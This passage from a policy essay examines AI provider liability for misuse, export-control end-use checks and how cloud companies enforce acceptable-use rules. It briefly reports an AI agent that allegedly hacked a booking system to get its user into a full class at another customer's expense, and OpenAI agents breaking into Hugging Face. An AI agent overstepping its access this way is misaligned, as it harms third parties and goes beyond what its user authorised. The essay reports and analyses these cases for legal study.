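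Neither change would remove what Ramakrishnan considers a perverse effect of liability, that it discourages companies from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. An internal memo estimating that 50 customers are fraudsters would be very useful to a plaintiff's lawyer. Although he defends negligence, he concludes that advance regulation, with government or independent experts checking developers' work, is "urgently required", so the choice of liability rule can't settle the whole question of misuse.

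### The new European rule

The European Union holds manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law and expressly includes software and AI systems, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts may presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence, and may relax the burden of proof when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

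A manufacturer is no less liable for a defective product when a third party's act also contributed to the damage. If a thief uses a security flaw in a smart lock to break into a house and injure its owner, the lock's maker can't reduce what it owes by blaming the thief. The same reasoning could apply when someone uses a defective model to hurt another person.

A victim of misuse would still have to show that the model was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use. A model that told anyone who asked how to poison a named person would probably be defective. It is much less clear that a model is defective if a criminal had to spend a week tricking it, and European courts will have to decide how much resistance to criminals the public is entitled to expect.

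The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of non-professional data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the debtor couldn't use it to recover her $400. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

It is still uncertain whether product liability applies to chatbots in the United States. Courts have usually regarded software as a service, as Ayanian notes, though the judge in *Garcia* treated the Character.AI app as a product for some claims.

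### The killing of Suzanne Adams

Two lawsuits against OpenAI may test how far a provider is liable for a user's violence. On 5 August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. According to the complaints, he had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT, which confirmed his delusion that people close to him were spying on him and trying to kill him.

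Adams's estate is suing in a California state court. Fortune (2025) reports that the defendants include OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and Microsoft, which allegedly approved the model's release despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. The estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the full chat history, which could make causation hard to prove. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over. The Adams case appears in the coordination order, Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

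The federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, is a separate suit by the estate of Soelberg, the killer. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause it because the state case covered much of the same ground. On 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, who had decided *Bouck* the month before, refused. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve every issue in the federal one. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective, whether OpenAI was careless or whether the chatbot caused either death. Hagens Berman, the estate's law firm, accurately describes the ruling on its website as a denied motion to dismiss, but this might suggest that the judge had examined the merits. As of 21 November 2026 the firm listed no later ruling.

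Seeborg's reasons are still relevant to misuse. He observed that a failure-to-warn claim depends on what OpenAI knew or should have known about the particular risk, and that suicide "may not be the same risk" as violence against someone else, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Evidence that OpenAI could foresee suicides might therefore not be enough for Adams's estate.

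The estates allege that the model helped create the belief Soelberg acted on, not that he used a working tool for a plan of his own. Their case is therefore closer to one about a faulty model than to the debt-collection fraud. A win for Adams's estate would show that a user's violent act need not defeat a claim, but we would learn less from it about the liability of a provider whose model only followed a criminal's instructions.

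### The agent that got into a full class

The case of the Australian whose agent allegedly got him into a full fitness class by hacking, at another customer's expense, is harder to classify. The user wanted a result he couldn't get by ordinary booking, but as far as the reports go he never asked for a break-in. It would be misuse if he had, and plainly the agent's fault if he had asked for a place on the waiting list. His instruction lies between the two, and its exact wording could matter a good deal. He would look reckless if he had said "Get me in, whatever it takes," but not if he had said "see if anyone cancels."

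Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, and some scholars would apply a similar rule to AI agents. But LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a legal wrong. It is doubtful that software with no legal duties can commit one. Negligence gives the displaced customer a more direct claim, at least in principle. She could argue that a provider should foresee that an agent with an impossible goal might break rules to reach it, especially after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would suit her claim well, because hacking is closely analogous to a crime. Her loss is too small for anyone to sue over, but the same behaviour in a hospital's appointment system could injure someone.

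Axios notes that responsibility in such cases can be divided. The provider might be at fault for an agent that tries to get around access restrictions, the user for giving it a careless instruction, and the booking company for poor security.

Criminal law is hard to apply to cyberattacks by AI agents because hacking offences generally require a human state of mind. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm of Georgetown University told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws in some cases. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm proposed letting victims sue developers and deployers over agents' cyberattacks, and making both strictly liable for serious injuries or deaths.

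Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, responded with the AI Agent Accountability Act. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that they had introduced the bill, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it. The fullest description is in a Taiwanese news digest, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). The bill would amend the main federal hacking law. An operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking.

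For developers, this would be close to a negligence standard with criminal penalties. Developers of the most capable models know that those models can hack, so liability would depend almost entirely on whether their precautions were reasonable. That threshold is far lower than the intent *Rosemond* requires for aiding and abetting. Roll Call, however, describes the planned test as "reckless design", which would require a developer to disregard a serious risk that it knew about. The choice of test could determine whether a developer is sued or prosecuted for an engineer's carelessness.

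The bill targets hacking by agents, so it wouldn't help the debt collector's victims. Other proposals are broader. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Under the earlier AI LEAD Act, a business that deploys a model could also be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

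### When the wrongdoer cannot pay

In many misuse cases the person most at fault has little money, is in prison or can't be found. The rules for dividing damages then determine how much the victim receives. Suppose a jury awards a murdered woman's family $6 million: $1 million for lost income and other financial harm, and $5 million for grief. The jury assigns 90 per cent of the fault to the killer, who has no money, and 10 per cent to a careless provider.

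- Under joint and several liability, the family can collect all $6 million from the provider, which may then try to recover the killer's share from him.
- Under proportionate liability, the provider pays only its own 10 per cent, or $600,000, and the family loses the rest.
- California generally combines the two in negligence cases. The provider would owe all of the financial loss but only its share of the damages for grief, a total of $1.5 million.

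Solowey objects that joint liability can make a company that was slightly at fault pay nearly all the damages for a murder. Proportionate liability leaves the loss with the victim's family, who were not at fault. Wentworth would have the manufacturer compensate the victim and then sue the wrongdoer. He accepts that a company selling something dangerous would in effect be insuring the public against its customers, and thinks this would give it a good reason to find out who those customers are. California's compromise seems easier to defend for a general-purpose model, at least where the provider's mistake was minor.

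Lawsuits also deter too little when the damages would exceed what a provider can pay. Even a rich company couldn't pay for a catastrophe that killed a million people. Weil suggests requiring liability insurance. For risks too large to insure, he would let courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Wentworth opposes punitive damages in most cases, because a company that has to pay far more than the harm it caused may abandon a useful product. He might make an exception where harm is common but few victims sue.

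The debt collector's victims might fit that exception. Hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $400, so a provider could be careless towards thousands of debtors and be sued by almost none of them. A class action or a suit by a state attorney general could combine their claims, but courts would still be reluctant to compensate purely financial loss.

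## What export-control end-use checks ask of a seller

In a negligence case, a court decides after the harm whether the seller should have asked more questions. Exporters can find out in advance much of what they need to ask. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), enforced by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), cover a wide range of goods, software and technology, including many with both civilian and military uses. A company can break these rules by shipping an ordinary item if it knows that the buyer has a forbidden purpose.

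### Controls on items, buyers and purposes

BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* bases a seller's obligations on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The item and the destination determine whether the seller needs a list-based licence. BIS publishes a Commerce Control List of sensitive items, including advanced AI chips, and a chart of the countries for which each one needs a licence. Since January 2026, BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) has allowed case-by-case review of applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China if the seller meets certain security requirements.

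Items that are not on the list fall into a category called EAR99, and sellers can usually export them without a licence. But BIS's catch-all controls apply to these items as well as listed ones. BIS's *§ 744.1 General provisions* summarises these controls, which make up Part 744 of the regulations. They prohibit unlicensed exports for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons activities, and restrict some exports for military uses. They also restrict sales to particular buyers, including those on the Entity List, a public register of organisations whose activities BIS considers contrary to US national security or foreign policy.

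Checking a buyer's name is much easier than checking its purpose. A seller can search the Entity List in a minute, and BIS can penalise an unlicensed sale to a listed buyer even if the seller misunderstood the rules. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) describes a settlement involving Exyte, a German company whose Chinese subsidiary had transferred EAR99 goods within China. Kharon, a seller of compliance research, quotes BIS's finding that the subsidiary "did not appreciate" that it needed a licence. Controls on a buyer's purpose, by contrast, usually depend on what the seller knows.

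### What counts as knowledge

BIS defines knowledge to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness if a seller consciously disregarded facts it knew or wilfully avoided learning others. This is a lower threshold than wilful blindness in criminal law, which also requires deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth. Under the regulations, a seller therefore knows that a buyer is building missiles if it thinks this is very probable, but not if it merely thinks that one buyer in a thousand might be doing so.

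BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance explains how a seller should act on this definition. It lists "red flags" that a buyer may be planning to divert an item to a forbidden use or user. For example, a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers, a customer turns down routine installation, or a freight company appears as the final destination. If there are no red flags, the seller can generally rely on what the buyer says and has no duty to investigate. If there is one, the seller must ask about it, and the sale can go ahead if the explanation is satisfactory. Otherwise the seller should refuse the order or submit the facts to BIS and wait. A seller that proceeds anyway risks a finding that it had "knowledge".

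Lepora and Goodin left open how much effort a supplier should put into finding out what a buyer intends. End-use checks give a practical answer. The seller has to do very little until something looks odd, and then has to do enough to explain it. This spares honest buyers with ordinary orders from questioning, but it will also miss a careful criminal with a plausible story.

The guidance also warns companies not to "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they will do with a product. A policy of avoiding bad news doesn't protect the company, and BIS usually treats it as a reason for a harsher penalty. Companies also need a way for employees to report suspicions to senior officials, because what one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge.

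Following the guidance does not guarantee protection. BIS (2004) proposed a safe harbour that would have incorporated the red flags. The proposal would also have deleted the guidance's statement that it "does not change or interpret the EAR", but that statement was still there in January 2026.

BIS can also tell a seller "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). In September 2020, according to Kharon, it sent a letter of this kind to Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, about sales of certain items to the Chinese chip maker SMIC. A seller that receives such a notice while goods are in transit can't continue with the transaction until it has a licence.

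### One sale, from order to refusal

Suppose a trading company abroad orders forty acid-resistant pumps from a US manufacturer and says they are for a dairy. The manufacturer's export manager would check the order roughly as follows.

1. She classifies the pumps. This model falls just outside the specifications on the Commerce Control List, so it is EAR99.
2. She checks the destination. The country is not under embargo, and EAR99 items don't need a list-based licence to go there.
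3. She searches for the trading company, the dairy and the shipping firm on the government's lists, and finds none of them.
4. She considers the purpose. Processing milk is not a forbidden use, and she could normally take the buyer's word for it.
5. She notices red flags. The pumps can handle much stronger acids than a dairy uses to clean its pipes, the buyer has turned down installation, and the delivery address belongs to a freight company.
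6. She asks for the dairy's address and a drawing of the equipment. The trading company replies that its client values privacy and offers to pay in advance.
7. She can now refuse the order or apply to BIS for a licence. She refuses, and keeps the correspondence because exporters have to keep records for five years.

If the dairy had sent a drawing that explained the unusual specification, and had its own engineers to install the pumps, she could have shipped them. If the drawing later turned out to be a good forgery, BIS would struggle to show that she knew about a weapons programme.

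A seller who can't explain an order has reason enough to stop the sale, even without proof that the buyer is a criminal. If she would rather not lose the sale, she can ask the government to decide whether it can go ahead.

### What Cadence knew

The export manager in this example wanted to know the truth, but a company's sales staff may have reasons to hide it. Cadence Design Systems, a California company that sells chip-design tools, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. Its customer was China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university. The US government had put NUDT on the Entity List in February 2015 for using American components in supercomputers that it believed supported nuclear explosion simulations.

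Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues on the day of the listing to say that sales would need licences. But according to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, the company's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying NUDT under the alias Central South CAD Center. BIS (2025) values the exports to that account at about $45.3 million.

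The subsidiary's employees knew who the customer was, since they had installed hardware on the university's campus. The head of sales in China told colleagues to use the alias in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". In 2019 one employee had another recall a weekly email and send a version that no longer linked the customer to the Chinese army. The subsidiary's employees also hid the destination from Cadence's compliance staff. Those involved in the sales earned commissions for meeting sales quotas.

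Cadence ended its business with the alias in September 2020 because of the connection to NUDT. But the next month it agreed to transfer the contracts to Phytium, a chip company that some Cadence employees regarded as effectively the same customer. BIS counted two violations from that transfer and 56 from sales through the alias. The criminal penalties were nearly $118 million and the civil penalty was $95 million. After each agency credited payments made to the other, Cadence owed a little over $140 million, about three times the value of the exports.

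Cadence was still responsible even though its compliance staff had been deceived. The case differs from the problem Florida's prosecutors face with OpenAI because several Cadence employees knew exactly what was happening. It also shows a weakness in name checks. Searching the Entity List for "Central South CAD Center" would have found nothing, but anyone who visited the customer would have seen that it was on NUDT's campus. A model provider whose sales staff earn commissions on a suspicious account could have a similar problem.

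### How checks fail through intermediaries

Cadence's subsidiary dealt directly with the university, but AI chips may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a data centre before anyone uses them. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that he blamed a global supply chain with many tiers. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also said Nvidia had complied with export controls.

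Senators questioned Huang about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Nvidia is investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates smuggled chips, after Megaspeed blocked some attempts to inspect shipments. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed. The Justice Department is also investigating.

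Huang has an obvious interest in saying the failure happened further down the supply chain, and his testimony doesn't show how many chips got through. But it is good evidence that a seller's checks on its own customers can miss what happens two or three sales later. BIS's red flags partly address this. One is a distributor ordering equipment it could never use itself, which leaves the real owner unknown. A customer refusing an inspection also seems like a reason to ask questions, and a seller that kept supplying that customer without getting a good explanation would be taking a risk.

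When checks on individual buyers are unreliable, the government can restrict exports to whole countries. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it considered the risk of diversion there too high. It exempted companies with US headquarters or a US parent if the exporter files reports. A country-wide licence requirement is harder to evade than a questionnaire, but an honest Malaysian hospital now has to wait for a licence because of smuggling by others in the region.

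### From chips to cloud computing and models

A Chinese company doesn't need to smuggle chips if it can rent time on them in another country. US officials have tried several ways to address these rentals, and most have not lasted.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. The proposal would also have required the companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule, and President Trump revoked one of the executive orders behind the proposal in January 2025.

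That same month, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, it would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and added controls on closed (unpublished) model weights. BIS also added a red flag for cloud companies that helped certain foreign customers train such models. A cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the finished model, because otherwise it might aid and abet an illegal export.

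Companies were to begin complying in May 2025, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the withdrawal removed the category for model weights. The red flag about training those models therefore no longer applies to anything.

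BIS took a narrower approach in guidance issued in May 2025. It warned that existing catch-all controls could require a licence for supplying chips or computing services if the supplier knew that a customer would use them to train a model for weapons or military intelligence on behalf of a Chinese company. The guidance also listed new red flags, such as a buyer that gives no installation address for its chips. The catch-all controls remain in force. In May 2026, according to *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, BIS added a reminder that companies with headquarters or a parent in China need a licence to receive advanced chips even if they operate elsewhere.

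BIS's rule on remote access, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. A seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. BIS will review applications case by case, and it exempts commercial recommender systems such as those that online shops use.

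Morrison Foerster points out that the rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after it has bought the chips. Data centres that were already providing these services have 90 days to get a licence to continue. The rule is interim, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

The chip seller now has to ask about its customer's customers, just as a model provider may need to ask about the end users of a business's product. But the seller only has to investigate who is renting the computing power and how much they rent, not what they do with it.

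The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would give BIS explicit authority over remote access to controlled technology, but it does not appear to have become law. The Korea Times reports that Congress was still considering further chip controls in December.

### Model providers that screen by country and ownership

Now that BIS has withdrawn the model-weight controls, US export rules don't generally stop a provider from selling ordinary hosted access to a Chinese-owned business. Some providers refuse anyway. OpenAI lists the countries where customers may use its API, and in July 2024 it began blocking more traffic from places not on the list, including China.

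In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions from customers' location to their ownership. It barred companies more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it doesn't offer its products, such as China. The ban applies wherever the customer operates. Anthropic said companies had been using foreign subsidiaries to get access, and that Chinese law could force them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

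BIS adopted a similar approach that month for buyers with owners on the Entity List. An exporter that knew about such an owner had to work out the owner's share. If it couldn't, it had to apply for any necessary licence. BIS suspended this requirement in November 2025, and the suspension is due to end on 9 November 2026.

Ownership checks make it harder to get around a restriction by opening an office in Singapore. They don't stop a buyer who goes through someone else's account, as customers did with the shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues examined. Ownership is also a poor guide to most misuse, since a Chinese-owned toy company may want help with its invoices and the founders of the fraudulent debt-collection start-up could all be American.

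### What a model provider could borrow

An exporter with a few hundred orders a month can telephone a buyer whose order looks strange, but an AI provider can't do this for each of the millions of requests it handles a day. It opens far fewer accounts, so it could check the identity and ownership of businesses that want unusually powerful or high-volume access, then use software to look for red flags. Since most alerts would be false, the provider should normally ask the customer about a red flag before closing the account, just as exporters ask buyers about red flags under BIS's guidance.

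Providers that host their models have better evidence than exporters do. The pump manufacturer relies largely on what a buyer says, but a provider can compare a customer's stated business with its requests. If a bakery's account starts asking for software that steals passwords, the provider has a red flag at least as clear as the one in BIS's example of a bakery ordering lasers, and it can stop the service immediately. A developer of open-weight models can't check requests or stop the service, and published software is mostly outside the EAR.

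The warning against self-blinding would also be useful. A provider that has agreed not to keep prompts could still follow it by running automated checks as requests arrive. If it turned off those checks for a profitable customer after receiving complaints, it would be acting more like the sales manager who tells buyers not to mention what a product is for.

The government's role would be much harder to copy. Export prohibitions are public, exporters can ask BIS to classify an item, and listed organisations can apply to be removed. A provider writes its own usage policy and decides alone whether a customer has broken it. A customer that it wrongly rejects may have nowhere to appeal, and a provider that can't decide has no licensing office to ask. Setting up an office to review every doubtful request would be absurd, though it might be workable for a few very dangerous uses.

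For some of those uses, the law already covers services. The 2011 Code of Federal Regulations forbids Americans to perform, without a licence, any service they know will directly assist in making chemical or biological weapons. BIS's current rules also restrict Americans' support for such work. A US provider that kept answering a customer it knew was designing a chemical weapon would probably be breaking these rules, whether or not its model was on a control list.

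There is no comparable rule for fraud, but BIS's approach to red flags would work well for the debt-collection start-up. The start-up's requests for ordinary payment reminders would raise no red flag, but the thirty complaints would, and the provider would then have to stop serving the founders unless they could explain the complaints. A court could use the same approach to decide what reasonable care requires, and providers could adopt it without waiting for a new law.

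## How cloud companies have enforced their acceptable-use rules

Unlike exporters, who ask questions before they ship, cloud companies mostly let customers sign themselves up, and look into what a customer is doing only after somebody complains. Cloud companies have occasionally cut off a well-known customer and publicly explained why, so their record is useful for judging how a model provider should treat a customer it suspects of misuse.

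### What the policy allows

An acceptable-use policy is the part of a cloud contract that lists what customers may not do. AWS bans illegal or fraudulent activity, incitement to violence, child sexual exploitation, spam and attacks on computer systems. It may investigate any suspected violation and disable the content responsible, and the customer must cooperate. Under AWS's Customer Agreement, a customer that learns an end user is breaking the terms must immediately suspend that user.

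Cloud customers may get little warning before enforcement. One clause in AWS's service terms gives them two business days after a notice to remove prohibited content. But ConductAtlas, a site that collects contract terms, quotes another clause that lets AWS suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" for a material breach.

The company normally knows too little about what its customers do to use these powers fully. A host stores files without reading them, and few businesses would keep their records with a host that read them. According to ITPro's *AWS to expand Trust and Safety team amid fight against harmful content*, AWS said in 2021 that it acts quickly when it receives reports of violations. Six days earlier, the Washington Post had found an Islamic State propaganda site on AWS's servers. AWS monitors customers more closely when it runs AI models for them on Bedrock, where it keeps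 and may review some customers' prompts.

### Hosting, security and delivery

A website depends on several suppliers. A host stores its content, and a delivery network keeps copies around the world so pages load quickly. A security service sits between the site and its visitors and filters out attacks, most commonly distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many computers flood a site with traffic until it fails. The domain name system (DNS) turns the site's name into the numerical address computers use to find it.

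Cloudflare, an American company, sells hosting, security and DNS services, and has different rules for each. Prince and Starzak explained the rules in *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach* in August 2022. If Cloudflare hosts the content, it may remove anything it believes is illegal or harmful. It ends security services for content that is illegal in the United States, but not for content that its staff find disgusting but is legal. It generally fights court orders that would restrict its DNS services.

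Cloudflare argues that companies deeper in the internet's infrastructure should be more reluctant to intervene, because those closer to the content can judge it better and act more narrowly. A social network can delete one post, while its host may have to take down the whole network. It also says that cutting off a site's security service leaves the content up but exposes the site to criminals who want to knock it offline. It adds that DNS restrictions apply worldwide, so one country's law could determine what people elsewhere can read. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also notes that security services and the registrars that sell web addresses often have few competitors (Fortune, 2017).

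Cloudflare's Prince and Starzak compare a security service to a fire department, which puts out fires in bad people's houses too. The comparison is too favourable to Cloudflare, because a fire department answers to a government rather than to shareholders. Tech Policy Press criticised the analogy and describes infrastructure companies' decisions as ad hoc, reactive and often opaque.

The argument for leaving enforcement to those closer to the content is persuasive when they are able and willing to deal with the problem, but much weaker when a site's operators welcome the abuse. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, conceded in 2019 that the law might need to move enforcement "further down the technical stack" for such platforms.

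### Amazon, WikiLeaks and Parler

In late November 2010, WikiLeaks began publishing more than 250,000 US diplomatic cables. The site had apparently moved from a Swedish host to Amazon to withstand DDoS attacks, according to Common Dreams (2010). On 30 November, staff of a Senate committee chaired by Joe Lieberman asked Amazon why it was hosting WikiLeaks. The next morning Amazon told them it had stopped hosting the site, and Lieberman called on other companies to do the same, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Amazon Severs Ties with Wikileaks*.

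In a statement reprinted in Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010), Amazon denied that a government inquiry had prompted its decision to stop hosting WikiLeaks. It said WikiLeaks had broken terms requiring customers to control the rights to their content and to ensure that it injured nobody. Boing Boing objected that US government documents have no copyright. Amazon's claim about injury was stronger, since human rights organisations had asked WikiLeaks not to expose activists whom governments might persecute. But the timing makes it hard to believe that the Senate inquiry had no influence. According to PBS NewsHour's *WikiLeaks Booted by Amazon, But Site Lives On* (2010), WikiLeaks' service was patchy for a morning, and the site returned to its Swedish host.

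Amazon gave Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, more warning. AWS says that over several weeks it repeatedly complained to Parler about posts encouraging violence. On 9 January 2021, three days after the riot at the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend all services late the following night. Parler admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that "potentially encouraged violence", which it blamed on a surge of new users.

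Parler sued, and Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore the service while the case continued. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) gives her reasons. Parler argued that its contract allowed it 30 days to fix a breach, but the next clause let AWS end the contract immediately if it had grounds to suspend the customer. Parler also alleged that Amazon had conspired to favour Twitter, but offered no evidence that the two companies had acted together, and AWS did not yet host Twitter's main service. Rothstein added that the public interest did not favour making AWS host incitement so soon after the riot. She found Parler's claims unlikely to succeed but did not dismiss them. By the time of the ruling, Parler had a bare-bones website through a Russian-owned service, according to Rosenblatt's *Parler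 loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* (2021).

### Cloudflare's three exceptions

Cloudflare cut off the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website, in August 2017. GoDaddy and Google had already refused to serve it after the far-right violence in Charlottesville, Virginia. But Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer* that he acted because the site's operators had claimed that Cloudflare secretly supported them. He relied on a term that let the company drop any customer at its "sole discretion". He told his staff that he had woken up "in a bad mood", according to Fox Business' *Cloudflare Axes Daily Stormer, But Acknowledges Slippery Slope*. Attackers took the site down as soon as Cloudflare stopped protecting it, but it returned shortly afterwards through a competitor that advertised its refusal to respond to legal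 process.

In August 2019, a man suspected of a mass shooting in El Paso, Texas, appeared to have posted a manifesto on the forum 8chan just before the attack. Cloudflare told 8chan it would end its service at midnight. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote in *Terminating Service for 8Chan* that the forum might not have broken the letter of the law, but he considered it "lawless by design".

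Prince and Starzak later wrote that, after both decisions, many more authoritarian governments asked Cloudflare to stop protecting human rights groups, often quoting the company's own reasons. They gave no figures, but the risk is plausible because a company that has dropped one site for being repugnant can no longer say it never does so. They concluded that Cloudflare should not have the power to end security services for such sites.

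Three days after publishing that conclusion, Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum known for stalking and harassment. Fortune (2022) reports that Clara Sorrenti, a transgender streamer, had started a campaign to make Cloudflare drop it. In *Blocking Kiwifarms*, Prince denied that the campaign was the direct reason. He said that threats on the forum had escalated into an emergency over 48 hours, and that police in several places were investigating too slowly. In a statement quoted by Initial Charge (2022), the forum complained of a "vague suspension notice" and no discussion, and said that no law enforcement agency had been in touch about a threat to life.

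### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The most instructive case for AI providers is Microsoft's review of the Israeli military's use of its technology in Gaza. Microsoft had promised not to read this customer's data. After press reports about the military's use, it interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents, and in May 2025 it announced that it had found no evidence of a breach of its terms (Microsoft, 2025). But it acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what Israel's defence ministry did on other companies' clouds.

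On 6 August the Guardian, working with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, the recordings were held in the Netherlands, and sources put them at up to 8,000 terabytes. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's storage and AI services.

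The investigators used Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, emails and data on how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands. Microsoft never opened the ministry's files. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments.

Privacy only partly explains what Microsoft missed. The Guardian traced the project to a 2021 meeting between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the unit's commander. It reported that the company and the unit had planned the transfer together. Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties* reports that the investigation also examined whether local staff had told headquarters everything they knew. A company's own employees, as well as its customer, can leave it badly informed, as with Cadence's sales to a Chinese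 military university.

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* announced changes that partly address this problem. They include stricter reviews before national-security contracts, closer oversight of employees who hold foreign security clearances, and a channel for raising concerns anonymously.

Microsoft's cut-off of Unit 8200 may have had little practical effect. The unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's report, weeks before Microsoft acted, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to use AWS. Israeli officials said the military had lost no capability (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*), but they would have had reason to say so even if it had.

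### How the cases compare

| Customer | Who raised the alarm | Was there already a rule? | Did the customer get a hearing? | Did it find another supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, 2010 | Press, then Senate staff | Yes, in broad terms | Apparently not | Yes, the same day |
| Daily Stormer, 2017 | Public critics and hackers | Only "sole discretion" | No sign of one | Yes |
| 8chan, 2019 | News of a shooting | No specific rule | Notice only | Yes |
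| Parler, 2021 | People reporting posts to AWS | Yes | Weeks of complaints, then about a day's notice | Partly, at first |
| Kiwi Farms, 2022 | Campaigners | Policy favoured keeping it | No | Prince expected it to |
| Unit 8200, 2025 | Journalists | Yes, against mass surveillance | Yes, a chance to justify its use | Reportedly planned to |

Outsiders raised the alarm in every case. But these disputes made the news, so they probably overstate how much companies depend on journalists and campaigners. Cloudflare alone receives thousands of demands a day to drop customers, and few attract attention. Still, a company that doesn't read its customers' content needs outsiders to report abuse and staff who can check those reports.

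Written rules helped less than one might expect. Amazon's rules covered WikiLeaks, but they were so broad that Amazon could also have applied them to many other customers, including newspapers that published the cables. Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance was more specific, so the ministry could have known in advance that storing a population's phone calls would break it.

Most of the customers found another supplier, which suggests that a single company's refusal has limited effect. Prince admitted that removing 8chan solved Cloudflare's problem but not the internet's. Moving still disrupts the customer, though. Parler went offline when it was growing fastest, and a smaller supplier may offer worse service or drop the customer as well.

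### Private power and the right to refuse

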